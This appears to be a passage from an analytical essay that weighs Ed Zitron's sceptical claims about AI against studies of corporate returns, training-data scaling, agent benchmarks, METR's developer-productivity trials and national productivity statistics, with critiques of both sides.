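Zitron wrongly treats the defect as permanent. In the same article he says that language models "cannot do and will never do" learning. The NANDA report predicted the opposite. It noted that Microsoft and OpenAI were already adding memory to their assistants, and it predicted that within about 18 months several companies would be tied to suppliers they could hardly leave. It found that the tools of 2024 and early 2025 were badly made for the job. That finding supports the bubble thesis only if tools stopped improving, which they didn't.

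The MIT NANDA report recommended agents with memory, connected by shared protocols, and named NANDA as one of those protocols. Wiblin objects that the researchers were selling or developing the solution to the problem they had identified, and that they disclosed no conflict of interest. An appendix does describe what NANDA builds, on page 23, so an attentive reader could have inferred the connection. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, a critique from the research firm Futuriom, went further and asked whether the study was a stealth marketing campaign.

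The report's authors need not have acted in bad faith. Werbach guessed that they were doing their best without appreciating academic standards, and Wiblin thinks the authors' products may well help. But Zitron had told his readers to trust Goldman Sachs's doubts because the bank profits from hype. By that reasoning, he should have discounted this report, because its authors had something to gain if existing AI tools looked bad.

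### What can be said for the report

The report calls its findings preliminary on the first page after the cover. Beside the table of pilots, it describes the figures as only "directionally accurate", and near the end it warns that its sample may be unrepresentative and that definitions of success varied between companies. The opening sentence of the summary states the 95% figure without any of these caveats.

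Some of the criticism is also weak. Raynovich argues that 95% of companies can't be failing, because Futuriom has collected more than 130 case studies in which companies describe gains from AI. He admits that the collection favours successes, so it can't show how common failure is. He also takes the energy industry's score of zero to mean that AI had brought it no gains, but the score measured market disruption. Wiblin shows that the sample is tiny, but then calls a 25% success rate, which may amount to three companies, "very impressive".

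The corrected figure doesn't vindicate AI either. Werbach likewise said that a bad study reporting failure is not evidence of success. If a quarter of pilots succeeded, the other three quarters did not do so within six months. Zitron could have made nearly as strong a case with that figure. Sukhareva (2025), in *GenAI Fails to Pay Off*, was not surprised by the poor returns, because most companies had been using AI for "nice to have" jobs far from their core business.

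### Other evidence on returns

Ten weeks after the Fortune story, a Wharton report seemed to show the opposite, that about 75% of companies were already getting a positive return. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, compares the two and suspects that the truth is somewhere between them, because dull results don't get shared. He adds that pilots are meant to test whether something works, so it is strange to expect profit from them.

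The two reports conflict less than their headlines do. A company can easily have a positive return from AI in general and no successful task-specific tool, so Wharton's 75% and the 5% in the table could both be right. Wharton's 75% does contradict the claim that 95% of organisations are getting nothing, unless the two teams studied very different companies. But executives who report a positive return may be defending a budget they approved.

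A study from 2026 can't show whether ChatGPT raised companies' revenue, though it at first seemed to offer the sceptics better evidence. *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the study had found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee. OpenAI had paid two of the researchers, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, as contractors, so a disappointing result seemed more believable. Fortune then clarified that the revenue figures dated from before the employees started using ChatGPT. At most, the result suggests that companies with high revenue per employee used AI no more than the rest.

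## Productivity and technical studies, and whether they still hold in 2026

Zitron also cites research on whether language models can keep improving and whether they make people work faster. He links to the two most important studies without naming them, so readers have to follow the links to learn who ran them and what they tested.

### Would the models run out of data?

In *Pop Culture*, Zitron warned of a "training data crisis" that could soon halt AI development or slow it dramatically. His evidence was a paper which, he wrote, found that a linear improvement in performance takes "an exponentially large amount of data". The wording matches *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, which Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues had posted in April 2024. (Zitron says it appeared in the journal Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. That is the name of a conference, and of the subject heading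 under which the authors posted the paper online.)

Udandarao and colleagues studied 34 models that learn from pictures with captions. Some of these match images to descriptions, and others generate images from text. The team counted how often particular concepts appeared in five sets of training data, then measured how well the models handled those concepts without further training. Performance rose with the logarithm of the count:

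performance ≈ a + b × log(number of examples)

Suppose a model recognises a bird species 40% of the time after training on 1,000 pictures of it, and 50% of the time after 10,000. By this formula, it would need 100,000 pictures to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%.

Zitron reported the finding correctly but didn't mention that it came from image models. Even if language models follow the same curve, the finding doesn't support his forecast, because a logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising. The curve also describes what happens when developers add more of the same data and change nothing else, and they changed a great deal. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* gives an example that Luu had already noted in 2024. A developer can make a model write much better code by running the code and letting the model try again until the tests pass. Luu also says that once someone had explained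 reinforcement-learning environments to him (simulated settings in which a model practises a task and gets a score), he needed only minutes to think of ways to generate new training data.

The paper does support Zitron's other point, that each improvement would cost more than the last. He quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said models then in development would cost up to $1 billion to train and that the figure might reach $10 billion or $100 billion within three years. Rising costs didn't stop progress, though they are a reason to ask who will pay for it. In August 2025 Zitron was still writing on Where's Your Ed At that the models had "clearly hit a wall".

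### Does AI make programmers faster?

Zitron's August guide to arguing with AI boosters also contains most of his evidence about work. He supports the claim that agents "don't work at all" with research by the business software company Salesforce, in which AI agents completed about 58% of single-step tasks and 35% of tasks with several steps.

The figures are a good reason to supervise an agent, but they can't show that it is useless. If a task takes a person ten minutes and checking the agent's attempt takes one, a 58% success rate cuts the average time to 5.2 minutes. That includes one minute to check and, in the 42% of cases where the agent fails, ten minutes to redo the work. If checking takes seven minutes, the average rises to 11.2, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Judging whether an agent saves time therefore requires measuring the time people spend with it as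 well as its success rate.

METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, made that measurement in a randomised trial. Zitron asked in the guide whether AI coding tools make people faster and answered, "I don't think so!" He added that "a recent study suggested they actually make software engineers slower". He doesn't name the study, but the description fits METR's trial, which had come out the month before.

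METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from their own projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers typically used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 models. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

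Zitron's sentence matches this result, and "suggested" is about the right strength for a trial with 16 people, but "software engineers" is too broad. METR called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting" (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *Study on AI Coding Tools*). That setting probably favoured working without AI, since a developer who knows a project well has less to gain from a tool that must work out how the code fits together.

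Some of the lost time also came from habits that people can change. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant recalled opening social media while the AI worked and staying there long after it had finished, though less so during the trial. The developer also repeatedly corrected the same small style errors, and thought that standing instructions to the model would prevent many of them.

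The developers' mistake about their own speed may be the most useful finding, because so much of the evidence in AI's favour is self-reported. Platformer cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92% of daily AI users reported being more productive. Platformer suspects that some, but not all, of that gain is an illusion. That is a sensible guess, but METR's trial shows why such a survey can't be treated as a measurement of productivity.

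### Programmers in 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 it no longer trusted the data, for reasons given in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). More and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understates the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. It also couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer had several agents running at once.

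The refusals don't prove that AI makes developers faster, since the developers in the first trial also believed it did and were wrong. Some people may just find the work less tiring with AI. Still, the 19% slowdown is a poor estimate for programmers today. METR's own researchers now think that wider use of AI has biased this kind of experiment against finding a speed-up, and the tools have changed a lot since early 2025.

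Chen and Stratton (2026) present much broader evidence in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes in work at companies that had adopted a tool with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted one. Both the simpler assistants and the newer agents raised coding productivity.

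But the companies' software output didn't rise by as much. With agents, colleagues took longer to review each piece of code, wrote more comments and asked for revisions more often. The companies chose when to adopt agents, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial would be. The findings are still hard to reconcile with the claim that AI makes engineers slower. They fit better with another point in Zitron's guide, that there is more to software engineering than writing code.

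### The missing productivity boom

If programmers are working faster, there might be some sign of it in the national statistics. Zitron (2026) looked for one in October in *How Has AI Changed The Economy?*, relying mostly on official data and his own calculations. He begins with a Goldman Sachs estimate that investment in AI would reach 1.9% of American GDP in 2026, and says that nearly all of AI's effect on growth comes from building data centres and selling chips. Construction will slow at some point, and then AI services, or the productivity gains from using them, will have to replace the lost growth.

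He then turns to the information and communications industry, which includes sales of AI software and rentals of AI chips. Its share of GDP in current dollars has been flat for two years. After adjusting for inflation, the share has grown steadily, but that growth has not sped up much since the AI boom began. Zitron thinks even the adjusted figure overstates growth, because the official price index for packaged software is lower than it was in 1997, while customers' actual bills have gone up. He attributes this gap to statisticians' adjustments for quality improvements.

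The distinction between building AI and using it is sound, and the doubts about software prices are worth taking seriously. But the industry's share of GDP measures only what sellers earn. If an insurer uses AI to settle claims faster, the gain appears in the insurance industry's figures, so Zitron can't use these numbers to show that AI has failed to make the rest of the economy more productive. He also bases his conclusion on sales in 2024 and 2025, before the AI companies earned most of their revenue.

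Torsten Slok of Apollo, whom Zitron quoted at the start of *Exit Liquidity*, wrote that "there are still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Moore reported in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (2026) that Slok also warned that mainstream companies were "pulling back" on AI spending.

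In February, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the past decade's 1.4% average, and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" after years of investment. But in May, Fortune (2026) reported that by many measures productivity growth had barely changed in recent years and had slowed in the first quarter.

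*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives about their companies' use of AI. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. The survey came out in February, so it can't reflect tools released since then.

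Brynjolfsson's figure doesn't show that AI caused the productivity growth. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it rises whenever the economy grows without much hiring, whatever the reason. One year of strong productivity growth is weak evidence of an AI effect, and a slow quarter is even weaker evidence against one.

National statistics are also poorly suited to detecting AI's effects. In The Argument, Piper puts the annual salaries of American software engineers and testers at about $250 billion, or roughly 0.8% of GDP. If AI made every one of them 20% more productive, the direct gain would be less than 0.2% of GDP, which would be almost impossible to detect if spread over a couple of years. Imas adds in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experiments usually test narrow tasks, with participants told to use AI and often trained to do so. Ordinary workplaces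 are messier, so a real gain in an experiment can shrink before it reaches a company's output.

Slok may be right that the data show no boost, but that is weak evidence that AI isn't helping anybody. Neither he nor Brynjolfsson can prove much with the available figures.

Zitron could have made a better argument from the same arithmetic. At 1.9% of GDP, AI investment in 2026 alone is more than double the salaries of all those software workers. The comparison is rough, because the data centres will last more than a year and serve customers abroad. Still, Piper thinks coding alone probably couldn't justify the planned spending unless AI keeps improving. A sceptic can accept every recent finding that AI makes programmers faster and still doubt that the investment will pay off.

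### Do the critics have a point?

Piper objects that Zitron can't dispute AI's usefulness for coding with current data, so he cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested much weaker models. She doesn't name the studies. Her point applies well to METR's trial if somebody cites it today to describe current tools. It doesn't apply to Zitron's use of the trial in August 2025, when it was a month old and had tested widely used models. It also doesn't apply to the October article or the quotation from Slok, because both used recent data. The problem with both is the limits of what that data can show.

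That is closer to the complaint in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, where Luu says that Zitron's numbers don't connect to a coherent argument. One example is a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", citing a fall in Facebook's monthly users, a figure that apparently came from an outside tracking firm. Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. Zitron's use of the training-data paper and the Salesforce tests has the same weakness, since in both cases he reports a real finding but draws a conclusion that it can't support. With METR's trial, however, he claimed roughly what the researchers had found.

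Luu's overall verdict, that Zitron is "wrong on roughly everything", is harder to assess because of how Luu chose the predictions. He asked ChatGPT for a list, without specifying right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the articles it linked to. He discarded cases where he thought ChatGPT had misread Zitron, most of which would have counted against Zitron. He also removed predictions that were untestable or almost certain to come true.

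Luu left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money. Luu reasons that the prediction deserves no credit because a company with large losses has to do one or the other. This is fair, but a list that ChatGPT compiled and Luu then pruned isn't a random sample. Luu also expects his article to contain several errors. Readers can check his individual verdicts, but the total isn't a reliable measure of Zitron's success rate. A forecasting record is also weak evidence of whether someone describes a study correctly.

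In a comment that Luu quotes, Juho Snellman says that "basically everything is made up or misrepresented" in Zitron's articles. The shortened Goldman Sachs quotation is a good example of what he means. But "basically everything" is too strong, because Zitron got METR's result right and stated the main finding of the training-data paper correctly, even though he left out what kind of model it tested. Snellman also alleges "intentional deception", but nothing in these cases shows intent.

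A fairer charge is that Zitron checks the studies he dislikes much more carefully than those he likes, such as the MIT NANDA report. In the guide on Where's Your Ed At, he went through an Oxford Economics report on young people's jobs and objected that it claimed without support that AI was displacing workers.

### Zitron's replies

Zitron says in the guide that his arguments are "consistent" and "deeply-sourced". In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, he explains why people dislike him, saying that his work is thorough and that this frustrates people whose own work is not. He wasn't answering any particular correction. He certainly reads a lot and provides plenty of links, but they don't make up for the fact that the training-data paper he links to is about image models.

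Zitron gave a more substantial reply in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* in August 2026, rejecting the charge that he has never used language models and describing some of his experiments. One model took half an hour to help him fix his son's Minecraft add-on. Another installed a Minecraft mod, then broke several things when he asked it to make a controller work. Three or four times, a model had explained a crash log to him. These are honest reports of mediocre results, but they are weak evidence of what a professional programmer can do with an agent.

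He then concedes that language models can be useful for "speeding up small units of work", as long as people never hand over their work product entirely. This is a change from a year earlier, when he doubted that AI coding tools made anyone faster, and it is a much easier position to defend. Chen and Stratton found that AI speeds up writing code, but that human review then delays the result.

The word "small" is already doubtful, though. Luu says that with a few minutes of his own time, he can now get AI to build a new text-search engine with its own compiler and adapt an existing search program to run faster on his machine. He estimates the project would once have cost more than a million dollars.
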